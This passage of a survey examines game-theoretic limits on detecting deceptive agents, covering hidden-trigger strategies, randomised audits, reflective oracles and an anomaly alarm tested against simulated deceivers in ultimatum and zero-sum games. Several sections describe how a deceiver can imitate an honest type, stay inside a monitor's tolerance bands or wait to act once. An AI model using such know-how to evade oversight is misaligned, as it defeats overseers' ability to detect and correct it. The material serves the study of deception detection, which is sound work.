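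### Who can afford to simulate whom

The side with more computing time has the advantage, because simulating a program normally takes at least as long as running it. If *D* needs ten minutes and the agent has eleven, the agent can run *D* and do the opposite. If the agent has only five, it has to act before *D* would finish, and an overseer with ten minutes can simulate the agent instead.

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, studied Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the other player wins if they differ. They proved that some computable strategy for the matcher does as well as possible in the long run against every opponent that runs in polynomial time. Such a strategy can list the possible opponents, discard any that don't fit the moves so far, and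 follow the majority of the rest. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining list, so with 1,000 candidates there are at most nine mistakes. But the matcher has to run all the candidates. No polynomial-time matcher can succeed against every polynomial-time opponent, because one of those opponents runs the matcher's own program and plays the opposite.

### Secrets and coin flips

An agent that lacks the detector's program can't run it, although it may learn a lot from past verdicts. Secrecy can also protect a deceiver, and the secret can be very small. In another of Fortnow and Whang's examples, a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma defects until its opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, then starts to cooperate. A program with 21 internal states can store a sequence of 20 moves. Whatever search strategy the opponent uses, and however much computing power it has, at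 least one sequence of this length won't appear in its first million or so moves.

An overseer who only interacts with an AI agent that has a hidden trigger would face the same problem. The agent's next move in ordinary use may be easy to predict, but the overseer may never find the input that changes its behaviour. Someone who read the 21-state program would see the sequence immediately.

Random choices protect a player even if its opponent knows everything except how they will turn out. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round of Matching Pennies loses only half the time on average, even to an opponent that has its code. An overseer can likewise choose at random which reports to audit. If an agent gains 1 point from an undetected lie and loses 5 from a detected one, auditing a random fifth of reports makes the expected payoff from lying 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Any audit rate above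 one in six deters the agent, and the overseer doesn't have to predict anything. The agent may know the audit rate, as long as it can't find out which reports will be audited.

### A known strategy with no computable best reply

An agent that can predict its opponent's every move may still be unable to work out the best response. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that some computable strategies in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have best replies but no computable ones.

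*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses the same basic device, which works roughly like a quiz. In round *n*, Bob asks Ann whether program number *n* will output 0 when given its own number as input. She answers yes or no by choosing one of two moves. Bob doesn't know the answer yet, but in each round he runs the earlier programs a little longer. If one of them halts and shows that Ann was wrong, he punishes her by holding down her payoff. If a program never halts, he punishes neither answer.

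A perfect set of answers exists, but no program can produce it. If Ann's program could, someone could write a second program that runs it to get Ann's answer about the second program, then outputs 1 if she answers yes and 0 if she answers no. By the same diagonal argument as before, every computable Ann eventually makes a mistake.

How much payoff Ann loses because of this depends on how she values future rounds. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first 66 rounds account for 99.9% of the total weight. Ann could in principle simulate Bob's responses to every possible sequence of 66 moves and choose the best, so a nearly optimal reply is computable, though not in any reasonable time. If only the long-run average counts, early success does not affect the result. For that case, Fortnow and Whang found a polynomial-time strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma against which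 every computable reply falls at least one point short of the best possible average, on a payoff scale from 0 to 4.

Dargaj and Simonsen showed exactly which games have this problem when players are scored by their long-run average payoff. A player is safe if the other player's move never limits the best payoff available to her. Both players are safe in Matching Pennies, because a player who can compute her opponent's next move can always win the round. A detector that earns one point for every correct verdict is also safe. The problem arises when Bob can reward or punish Ann, as an agent might by withholding cooperation from an overseer that investigates it.

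The quiz also requires unlimited memory, because Bob has to keep track of ever more programs. Zame and Nachbar note that if the opponent is a finite automaton, with a fixed number of internal states, a program can always find a best reply. Any real computer has finitely many states, so for real AI agents the obstacle is the size of the calculation.

### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

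In practice, a detector rarely has the other agent's code, so it must learn to predict the agent from its behaviour. Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that such learning can fail even for perfectly rational players with unlimited computing power. Their players repeatedly play Matching Pennies for prizes such as ice cream and crisps, and neither knows how much the other values each prize.

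If A predicts that B will probably play tails, A plays tails for certain to match. If B is good at predicting too, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if they randomise. But a strictly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and for given tastes this happens at just one forecast of the opponent's play. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and so at most about a million possible forecasts. If tastes vary continuously, the chance that any of these forecasts makes B exactly indifferent between heads and tails is zero.

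This version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- The game is close to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their actions.
- Chance sets each player's payoffs once, from a continuous range, and only that player learns them.
- Both players are perfectly rational, discount the future and learn only from observed actions.

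If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. The forecasts can sometimes be good, but they fail "a positive fraction of the time", according to the abstract of the journal version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001).

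An overseer choosing whether to inspect and an agent choosing whether to lie are in a similar position. But the overseer can avoid several of the conditions. It may be able to read the agent's code or internal states, and it can randomise its inspections without being exactly indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. It may also need to know only how often the agent lies, not when it will. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer can find regular patterns in the behaviour of players who can't predict each other, so a third party could learn how often the agent lies.

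### Beliefs that no model can contain

Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, asked whether a model can include every belief that two players might have about each other. They say that Bob "assumes" a statement about Ann if it is his strongest belief about her, the one that implies all his others. Now consider this situation:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

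Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then the assumption she attributes to him is true, so she shouldn't think it is wrong. If she doesn't, the assumption she attributes to him is false, so she should think it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can be in this situation.

A simpler result about such models comes from counting. If Bob has 3 states of mind, Ann's belief about which of them are possible can be any of 7 non-empty sets, so she needs at least 7 states of her own. Bob then needs at least 127 states to represent Ann in the same way, which means Ann needs even more. The two can't both have a state for every such belief about the other, even with infinitely many states.

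The main theorem is stronger because it covers only statements that the players can express. If their language includes first-order logic ("not", "every", "some") and a way to describe which states each player considers possible, then there is a possible statement about one player that the other can't assume.

Brandenburger and Keisler also described models that the theorem doesn't rule out. A model can let both players believe any possible statement if it doesn't also have to let them assume it. A model can also be complete for both players if their language lacks "not". The most useful result for an overseer is that a model can let one player assume anything about the other, as long as the reverse isn't true. In the counting example, Ann can represent every possibility about Bob if she has 7 states and he has 3.

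### Can a shallow agent model a deeper one?

Researchers often say that an agent logically cannot model one that reasons more deeply than it does. Alon and colleagues make this claim and write that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones. They use this to motivate their simulations of an ultimatum game, in which the shallower player can only raise an alarm. For support, they cite Pacuit and Roy's survey on self-reference and work by Zame and Nachbar.

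The theorems above don't establish this. Zame and Nachbar's result is about finding the best reply to an opponent whose moves Ann can already predict by running its program, and it doesn't involve depth. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem shows that a model of two players must leave something out, but it doesn't show that the gap is on the shallower player's side. Foster and Young's players have no fixed depth.

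The limit comes instead from how researchers build level-based models. In the I-POMDPs that Alon and colleagues use, each agent has hypotheses only about opponents one level below it. It therefore has no hypothesis for an opponent that reasons more deeply, just as the naive seller had none for the bluffing buyer.

A small change lets the naive seller allow for a bluff without an extra layer of belief. When the buyer fetched the apple from 1 step away instead of the orange from 9, the seller could only conclude that the orange was worth at most 9 to the buyer. Suppose the seller also considers a second kind of buyer that always takes the nearer fruit, a belief-free rule of the sort an I-POMDP allows. If both kinds of buyer are equally likely at first, all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, and neither kind chooses at random, the probability that the orange is worth more than 9 after this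 choice is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, instead of zero.

Fortnow and Whang's matching player learns to predict a level-10 opponent as readily as a level-1 opponent, provided the opponent's program fits the time limit, because its list of opponents does not refer to depth. Deeper agents are still usually harder to predict, because they compute more and because a behavioural rule that fits them in one setting may fail in the next. These obstacles are serious, but more computing power or better data can reduce them, which would not be true of a logical barrier.

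The original claim is partly right. Two deterministic agents can't both predict each other if one does the opposite of what it expects the other to predict, even when the agents have equal depth.

### Reflective oracles

The diagonal argument fails if the predictor may randomise its answers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, build on this idea with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p*, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, its answer may be random.

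A program can ask the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be false. Always answering no would also be false, because the program would then always output 1. The only consistent oracle answers yes half the time, which makes the program output 1 half the time. If an agent decided whether to lie in this way, an overseer with the oracle couldn't tell whether the agent's next report would be honest, but it would learn that the agent lies half the time, which is reason enough to inspect it.

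No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right one, although nobody can tell how close the current answer is. Two AI agents that monitored each other this way would also have to use the same oracle, because several consistent ones may exist and agents relying on different ones could make incompatible predictions. In practice, they would have to agree on an approximation and trust that neither had tampered with it.

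### A grain of truth

Agents that learn about each other by Bayesian updating face a related problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each starts by giving a positive probability, however small, to what the other actually does. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, identified a conflict between learning to predict and choosing the best action. Foster and Young illustrate it with two players of Matching Pennies who each believe that the other tosses a biased coin. Each responds by playing heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others, so both beliefs are false.

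Small sets of strategies can avoid this. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each assume that their opponent will cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect from then on. The best response to these beliefs is also a strategy of this kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set they consider.

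Leike and colleagues (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a very large set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. It includes every computable strategy, as well as the optimal strategies for Bayesian players who are uncertain which member of the set they face. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game, their Bayesian players converge to an equilibrium in which neither could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

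Bayes-optimal players who don't know the game may not approach an equilibrium, because an agent that fears a permanent loss may never try the action that would show its fear to be unfounded. An overseer could avoid a revealing test for the same reason. Wyeth and colleagues' agents use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. They therefore explore enough to approach an equilibrium, and their strategies are limit-computable.

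This is consistent with Foster and Young, because Wyeth and colleagues allow only games from a countable list, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range almost never match a game on such a list. Their Thompson samplers also randomise even when they are not indifferent between actions.

Applying the result to two AI agents would require a shared oracle, beliefs broad enough to include each other's strategies, and an unlimited number of rounds. Wyeth and colleagues guarantee convergence only in the long run, which offers little protection against an agent that needs to deceive only once. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't ensure honesty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, two players who predict each other perfectly may defect forever.

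### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate even if they meet only once. The simplest such program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own, so changing a single comment prevents cooperation. Simulating the other program avoids this problem, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that avoids endless mutual simulation. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two copies of the program play each other and ε is 5%, the chain of simulations is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates without simulating, and each of the others copies that choice.

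An opponent does worse by always defecting against Oesterheld's program than by always cooperating with it. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects, so that opponent averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, while one that always cooperates gets 3.

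The stopping rule also ensures that the simulation ends when Oesterheld's program faces the contrarian, an agent that simulates the program and does the opposite. If Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *q*, the contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − *q*. Then *q* = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/(2 − ε), or about 51%. Both agents therefore cooperate with probability close to one half, much as they would with a reflective oracle.

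This method needs only ordinary computers, unlike the oracle. But two AI agents monitoring each other would each need the other's code, proof that the other is running it, and enough computing power for about 20 runs. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. If it can tell, it can cooperate whenever it is simulated and defect when the choice is real, getting a payoff of 4 instead of 3 every time.

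## An ultimatum game in which the shallower player raises an alarm

Alon and colleagues designed an alarm for a detector that can't read or simulate a deceiver. The detector stops cooperating when the other agent behaves unlike any kind of agent it knows, the same principle as in their example of the parasite among the ants. They tested the alarm in two simulated games in the version of their study published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2026.

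The agents are I-POMDP planners, with levels numbered from −1 as in the simulated shop. An agent at level −1 does not model anyone, and an agent at any higher level models others as one level below itself.

### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets four conditions:

1. The policy is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other policy.
2. For at least some of the time, the victim considers a wrong type at least as probable as the deceiver's true type.
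3. This false belief leads the victim to act in a way that is worse for the victim and better for the deceiver.
4. The deceiver models others more deeply than the victim does, so the victim can't recognise the deception.

The harm a false belief does to the victim is measured by comparing its action with the one it would choose if it reasoned deeply enough to see through the deception. The victim can't make this comparison itself, but it can compare the reward it gets with the reward it expected, and the alarm uses this second comparison.

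The condition about depth is the most questionable, because it rules out deception between two equally deep agents, whatever they do. An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), left this condition out of the definition and used depth only to explain why deception succeeds.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives an example that this rules out. A signaller is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending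 if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and only 1 by retreating, so it bluffs, and the target leaves it alone. Sahbane and colleagues count this as deception, because the signaller intends to influence the target's decision and the target acts on a false belief that the signaller doesn't share. But the signaller doesn't need to reason more deeply than the target. Even a target that knows the signaller's whole strategy can do no better than leave every defender alone, which is right 90% of the time. Deeper reasoning wouldn't tell it whether this signaller is weak. The definition used by Alon and colleagues therefore covers only deception that exploits a difference in depth.

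### Passing for a random sender

The main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest. If the receiver rejects, both get nothing for that round.

The level-0 receiver knows of three types of sender, all at level −1. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, whatever the receiver does. The other two are threshold senders, one that wants to keep more than 0.1 of each unit and one that wants more than 0.5. Threshold senders open with an offer close to zero and raise it after a rejection. Once the receiver has accepted an offer, they never offer more.

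The receiver's best response depends on the sender's type. It can push a threshold sender's offers up by rejecting them, so it does this until the sender won't go any higher or too few rounds remain to make up for the lost income. It can't influence a random sender, so it accepts every offer and expects an average of 0.5 per round.

Alon and colleagues also count the strategic rejections as deception, arguing that they plant false beliefs in the threshold sender. This fits poorly with their own conditions, because a level −1 sender has no beliefs about the receiver.

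A level-1 sender also wants to keep more than 0.1 or 0.5, but it can simulate the receiver's reasoning. The receiver accepts any offer from a random sender, and the level-1 sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, and then lowering its offers sharply.

For example, suppose the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely, and the sender opens with an offer of 0.7. A random sender does this one time in 11. If a threshold sender does it one time in 1,000, the receiver's beliefs change as follows:

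| Type of sender | Probability before the offer | Chance of opening with 0.7 | Probability after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.3% | 9.1% | 97.8% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

No later offer can rule out a random sender, because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.7. But low offers are more typical of threshold senders. If a threshold sender would offer 0.2 next with 30% probability, then an offer of 0.2 lowers the probability of a random sender, but only to 93%. A long run of low offers could eventually outweigh the opening, but the level-1 sender anticipates the receiver's updates when it plans, so it can avoid a sequence that would reveal that it isn't random. In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type the most probable throughout the game.

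The level-1 sender with the threshold of 0.1 kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected, and the one with the threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. This trick works only because the receiver's list includes a random type. Alon and colleagues point out that without one, the sender could instead imitate any other type that the receiver treats better than the sender's true type.

### How the alarm works

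The alarm, which they call the ℵ-mechanism after the Hebrew letter aleph, applies two tests to each known type in every round. One looks for unusual patterns in the offers:

1. The receiver simulates 200 histories of offers from this type, adding one offer to each history per round.
2. It compresses each history with gzip, a common file-compression program, and records how much it shrinks. Repetitive histories shrink the most.
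3. It compresses the real history. The type passes if the real history shrinks by a typical amount.

A parameter δ determines what counts as typical. At δ = 0.1, the result for the real history must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated results, and at δ = 0.3, between the 30th and 70th. A sender that repeatedly offers 0.1 fails the test for a random sender because its history shrinks too much.

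The other test compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals it would expect from each type. Alon and colleagues illustrate this with a trickster who buys a drink from a vending machine and then pulls the coin back out. Even without a model of how the trick works, the machine can detect that it has dispensed more cans than it has collected coins.

The reward test also uses simulated results and percentiles, with a parameter ω in place of δ. A receiver that accepts six offers from a random sender gets 3 on average, and between about 2 and 4 in 80% of cases. At ω = 0.1, a receiver that has only 1.2 after six rounds can therefore rule out a random sender. A type also fails the test if the reward is unexpectedly high, although a designer could switch this check off. In the algorithm, larger values of δ and ω make their respective tests stricter, although Alon and colleagues sometimes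 describe a small ω as the stricter setting.

If a type fails either test in any round, the receiver excludes it for the rest of the game, because senders in the model can't change type. The alarm goes off once the receiver has excluded every type.

Security software uses similar methods to spot a hacker who has taken over someone's account. Many of these systems need labelled examples of past attacks, but the ℵ-mechanism doesn't. With three types, 200 histories per type and 12 rounds, the receiver compresses at most 7,200 short simulated histories, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The number of histories doesn't depend on how deeply the deceiver reasons. Planning gets harder for the deceiver, however, because the deceiver now has to work out which offers will pass the tests.

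The alarm is difficult to tune because the receiver has no model of the deceiver. The receiver can estimate the rate of false alarms in advance by simulating the types it knows, but it can't estimate how many deceivers the alarm will miss.

### A threat the receiver must carry out

Once the alarm goes off, the receiver stops acting on its beliefs about the sender. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every remaining offer, a strategy known as grim trigger. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it switches to minimax, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

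Rejecting every offer also hurts the receiver, since even 0.1 per round is better than nothing. The threat works because the receiver carries it out automatically and the level-1 sender can foresee this by simulating the receiver. If the receiver reconsidered after the alarm, it would see that it was better off accepting the low offers. The sender would foresee that too, and the threat would no longer deter it.

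The idea comes from research on how people react to disappointing partners. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) analysed a ten-round game played by 93 pairs of people. In each round, an investor got 20 units and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors suddenly stopped investing after a poor return, which an earlier I-POMDP model of the game rarely predicted.

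Hula and colleagues added a variable for irritation, which rises whenever a partner returns less than the player expected. An irritated player ignores everything it has learned about the partner and stops planning ahead. In one real game, the investor twice invested nothing after a poor return. The earlier model produced these two zero investments in 11% and 13.5% of its simulations of that game. The new model, which also allowed for investors' caution about risk, produced them in 43% and 53%.

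Irritation is milder than grim trigger because it falls again when the partner does better than expected. In one simulation, a trustee who understood this made up for a poor return with a generous one, and cooperation continued. A trustee who didn't understand it missed the chance, and investments stayed low for the rest of the game. This kind of graded response lets an honest partner restore cooperation after a mistake, but it lets a deceiver do the same after cheating, so a detector that used it would have to watch for partners that alternate between cheating and making amends.

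### What the receiver gains and loses

With the alarm in place, the level-1 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers rather than make only low ones. At δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's was more than 40% lower than without the alarm. The senders eventually set off the alarm anyway. When Alon and colleagues raised δ to 0.3, the sender with the threshold of 0.1 did so after six rounds.

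A lower ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's doesn't necessarily mean the receiver is better off. If the sender keeps 0.9 per round and the receiver gets 0.1, they have 10.8 and 1.2 after 12 rounds, a ratio of 9. If the alarm instead ends the game after six rounds, when they have 5 and 1, the ratio is only 5, but the receiver has 0.2 less.

The receiver's own reward depended heavily on the settings. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω and compared the receiver's average reward per round with the 0.1 it would get from a deceiver without the alarm:

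| Sender | Without the alarm | With δ and ω both low | With stricter settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.2 | less than half the original reward in some cases |
| Level 1, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | above 0.1 only if both are 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | about 0.4 | close to 0 in the strictest cases |

The two deceivers react differently because one gains more than the other from imitating a random sender. A random sender offers 0.5 on average. A level-1 sender with a threshold of 0.1 can match this and still keep 0.4 per round more than its minimum, so it has good reason to keep imitating. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from imitation. If the settings are strict, this sender soon sets off the alarm and both players lose most of their income, so the threat fails to protect the receiver.

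The alarm also often goes off when the sender really is random. With δ and ω both at 0.1, the probability of a false alarm stayed below one half, but at the strictest settings it rose to almost 1. The design of the tests explains much of this. In any given round, a random sender's total falls outside the permitted range about a fifth of the time at ω = 0.1 and about three fifths of the time at ω = 0.3. A single such failure in 12 rounds permanently excludes the random type. The pattern test caused more of the false alarms in the early rounds, and the reward test caused more later.

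Whether the alarm helps the receiver therefore depends on how common deceivers are. With both parameters low, the receiver gains about 0.1 per round against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 and loses about 0.1 per round against a random sender. If it meets only these two kinds of sender, it benefits from the alarm only when more than half of them are deceivers.

An alarm is also weak evidence if deceivers are rare. Suppose one sender in ten is a deceiver, and the alarm goes off for every deceiver and for 40% of random senders. Then only 22% of alarms are triggered by deceivers. A receiver that ends the relationship after an alarm would mostly be punishing random senders.

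### A deceiver with an alarm

Alon and colleagues also tested the alarm in a zero-sum game. Chance picks one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row while the other chooses a column. The number in the chosen cell is what the column player pays the row player:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
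| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. The players learn their rewards only at the end, so the column player has to infer the table from the row player's moves.

A level −1 row player who knows the table assumes that the column player chooses at random. In table 1, top earns 2 on average and bottom earns 0.67, so it favours top. In table 2, it favours bottom for the same reason. A level-0 column player can therefore tell which table is in use and choose the column where it loses nothing, which is middle in table 1 and left in table 2.

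A level-1 row player exploits this inference. If table 1 is in use, it opens with bottom. The column player concludes that table 2 is in use, chooses left and loses 4. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points, close to the 8-point gap when the row player wins 4.

Bottom is a risky choice in table 1 because the row player loses 2 if the column player chooses right. A level-2 column player expects the trick and chooses right. The level-1 row player has no model of an opponent who sees through the trick, so it attributes these choices to chance and keeps losing.

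Alon and colleagues then gave the alarm to the level-1 row player, the original deceiver, which is now the shallower player. The row player can't use the reward test because it doesn't see its rewards. But a level-0 column player's choices should hardly vary, so the row player can use a simpler pattern test that compares how often its opponent has chosen each column with how often a level-0 player would. At δ = 0.1, if a level-0 player would choose left 90% of the time, the opponent must have chosen left between 81% and 99% of the time to pass the test. These observed shares swing widely in the first few rounds, so they let δ change during the game.

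When the level-2 player's choices set off the alarm, the row player switches to minimax. In table 1, top never earns less than 0, but bottom can lose 2, so the row player plays top, as an honest level −1 player would. The column player's best reply is middle, and both get 0 from then on.

In this game the alarm makes a deceiver behave honestly, and the player who raises it loses nothing by responding. An opponent who knows the payoff table can always hold the row player to 0 by choosing the right column. In the ultimatum game, however, the two players could share 1 unit in every round, so a receiver that responds with grim trigger gives up its part.

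### What the alarm misses

A level-1 sender knows how the alarm works, so it can look for the most profitable behaviour that passes both tests. Alon and colleagues argue that the alarm still helps, because a deceiver can't profit without departing at some point from the behaviour it is imitating. The alarm's settings determine how far the sender can depart without setting it off. Over 12 rounds, a receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender gets 6 on average, and between 4.6 and 7.4 in 80% of games. At ω = 0.1, a sender that also passed the pattern test could hold the receiver to about 4.6, 23% less than the receiver expected but still far more than the 1.2 it gets without the alarm. The receivers in the simulations got less than 4.6 because the senders set off the alarm before the end.

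The threat also weakens as the game goes on, because the receiver has fewer future offers left to reject. Alon and colleagues therefore suggest preparing for last-minute betrayal, even by a sender that has been unusually generous.

A sender that makes random offers for all 12 rounds escapes the alarm but gains little. Perfect imitation matters more when an agent can do all its damage in a single action, because the agent can behave normally until then.

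The alarm also would not catch the weak signaller that bluffs by defending. The target expects one defender in ten to be weak, and over many games one in ten is. Its observations and rewards match its expectations, although it is wrong about every weak signaller it meets.

Conversely, an honest agent can set off the alarm if it makes mistakes, has unusual goals or reasons less deeply than the detector assumes. Alon and colleagues didn't test this, because every sender missing from their receiver's list was a deceiver. They suggest adding all shallower levels to the list and replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits. Erratic behaviour would still be a problem because it makes both normal and abnormal behaviour harder to recognise.

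No single setting was best against every sender, so a detector would have to know roughly which sender it faced to choose the best setting. Deeper deceivers may also be better at finding behaviour that passes the tests. The deepest opponent in the simulations was the level-2 column player, and Alon and colleagues leave deeper ones to future work.

They also propose using a similar alarm on language models, but haven't tried it. Software would compare a model's output with the output expected in that context, and the operator could block people who use the model to manipulate others. This would be much harder than monitoring the ultimatum game, where the receiver knows three types of sender exactly and can simulate each 200 times. An overseer would need a comparable model of honest answers, which can vary in far more ways than offers between 0 and 1. For the reward test, it would also need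 to measure how well users did compared with what they had expected, which may not be clear until long after the conversation. Such an alarm can respond only after the agent has acted, whereas *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes a way to predict deception from an agent's internal representations before it commits to an observable outcome.

A detector could respond to an alarm by modelling the other agent more deeply instead of retaliating. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon names agents that adjust their depth of modelling to the opponent and the situation as a next research goal. Alon and colleagues caution that deeper modelling could start a computationally demanding arms race, and that a deceiver who knows how the detector learns could also manipulate that learning.

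## Modelling too deeply: false suspicion and the race for depth

A detector that reasons too shallowly can miss a bluff, but one that reasons too deeply can also make mistakes. Top, de Weerd and colleagues show why with a game in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*. Players choose actions arranged in a circle, and a player scores a point for each opponent they are exactly one step ahead of. Suppose Bob expects Ann to play 5, so he plays 6. If Ann foresees this, she plays 7 and scores. If she overestimates Bob and expects him to play 8, she plays 9 and gets nothing. Ann does best when she reasons exactly one layer deeper than Bob, but she usually doesn't know how deeply he reasons.

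### Reading strategy into simple behaviour

Over-mentalizing means crediting someone with more elaborate reasoning than they actually did. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the example of a friend who doesn't wave back when you wave in the street. The simplest explanation is that your friend didn't see you. A more elaborate one is that your friend saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you there to upset you by not waving.

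They simulated it in the 12-round ultimatum game from the previous section, with levels again numbered from −1, and ran each pairing of sender and receiver 20 times. The new player is a level-2 receiver, which expects either a random sender or a level-1 sender that pretends to be random. Each receiver wants a minimum share of either 0 or 0.35.

The extra depth helps the receiver against a level-1 sender. The level-2 receiver recognises the sender's pretence and responds with its own. If its minimum is 0, it rejects low offers as if its minimum were 0.35. The sender believes this false minimum because it can model only level-0 receivers. A sender that wants to keep more than 0.5 then raises its offers. The trick has little effect on a sender that wants only 0.1, because its offers were already fairly generous.

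The level-2 receiver is too suspicious of a sender that really is random. It needs about 5 rounds to recognise one, compared with 2 for a level-0 receiver, because it also expects random-looking offers from a deceiver. The delay itself has only a limited effect on its reward.

The receiver loses more against a level −1 threshold sender, which opens with zero and raises its offers only if rejected, because the receiver's list of possible sender types doesn't include this one. A random sender opens with zero one time in 11, and a level-1 sender pretending to be random hardly ever does, so a zero opening makes the receiver almost sure that the sender is random. It therefore accepts most of the low offers, and the sender has no reason to raise them. Twelve offers of 0.1 would give the receiver 1.2 in total, whereas rejecting six offers and then receiving 0.5 in each of the six remaining rounds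 would give it 3.

Alon and colleagues present over-mentalizing mainly as a source of false suspicion, but this receiver's most damaging mistake is to think that the sender has no strategy. That belief also gives the receiver less reason to reject, and only a rejection would show that the sender can be influenced.

Both errors arise because the receiver's list of possible senders is too short. If it also kept the threshold senders on the list, and considered them together as likely as a random sender, an opening offer of zero would make it about 92% sure that it faced a threshold sender. As with the naive seller in the shop, a broader list helps without another layer of belief.

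A detector that allows for mistakes is also less likely to see malice. Alon and colleagues repeated the simulations with agents whose choices were much noisier. The level-2 receiver then mistook a random sender for a level-1 sender with modest demands that was acting erratically, so it was still wrong but no longer suspected a trick. However, the noise also meant that even the level-0 receiver could barely tell the types of sender apart. Alon and colleagues suggest that over-mentalizing may help explain paranoia in people, although they tested only simulated agents.

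AI agents can also look deceptive because they know too little. Piazza (2026), in *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that deceptive behaviour can emerge from incomplete information as well as from conflicting goals. A detector that always attributes such behaviour to a plan would misdiagnose an agent that knows too little, and the agent might be punished when it only needed better information.

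### What a suspicious seller stops learning

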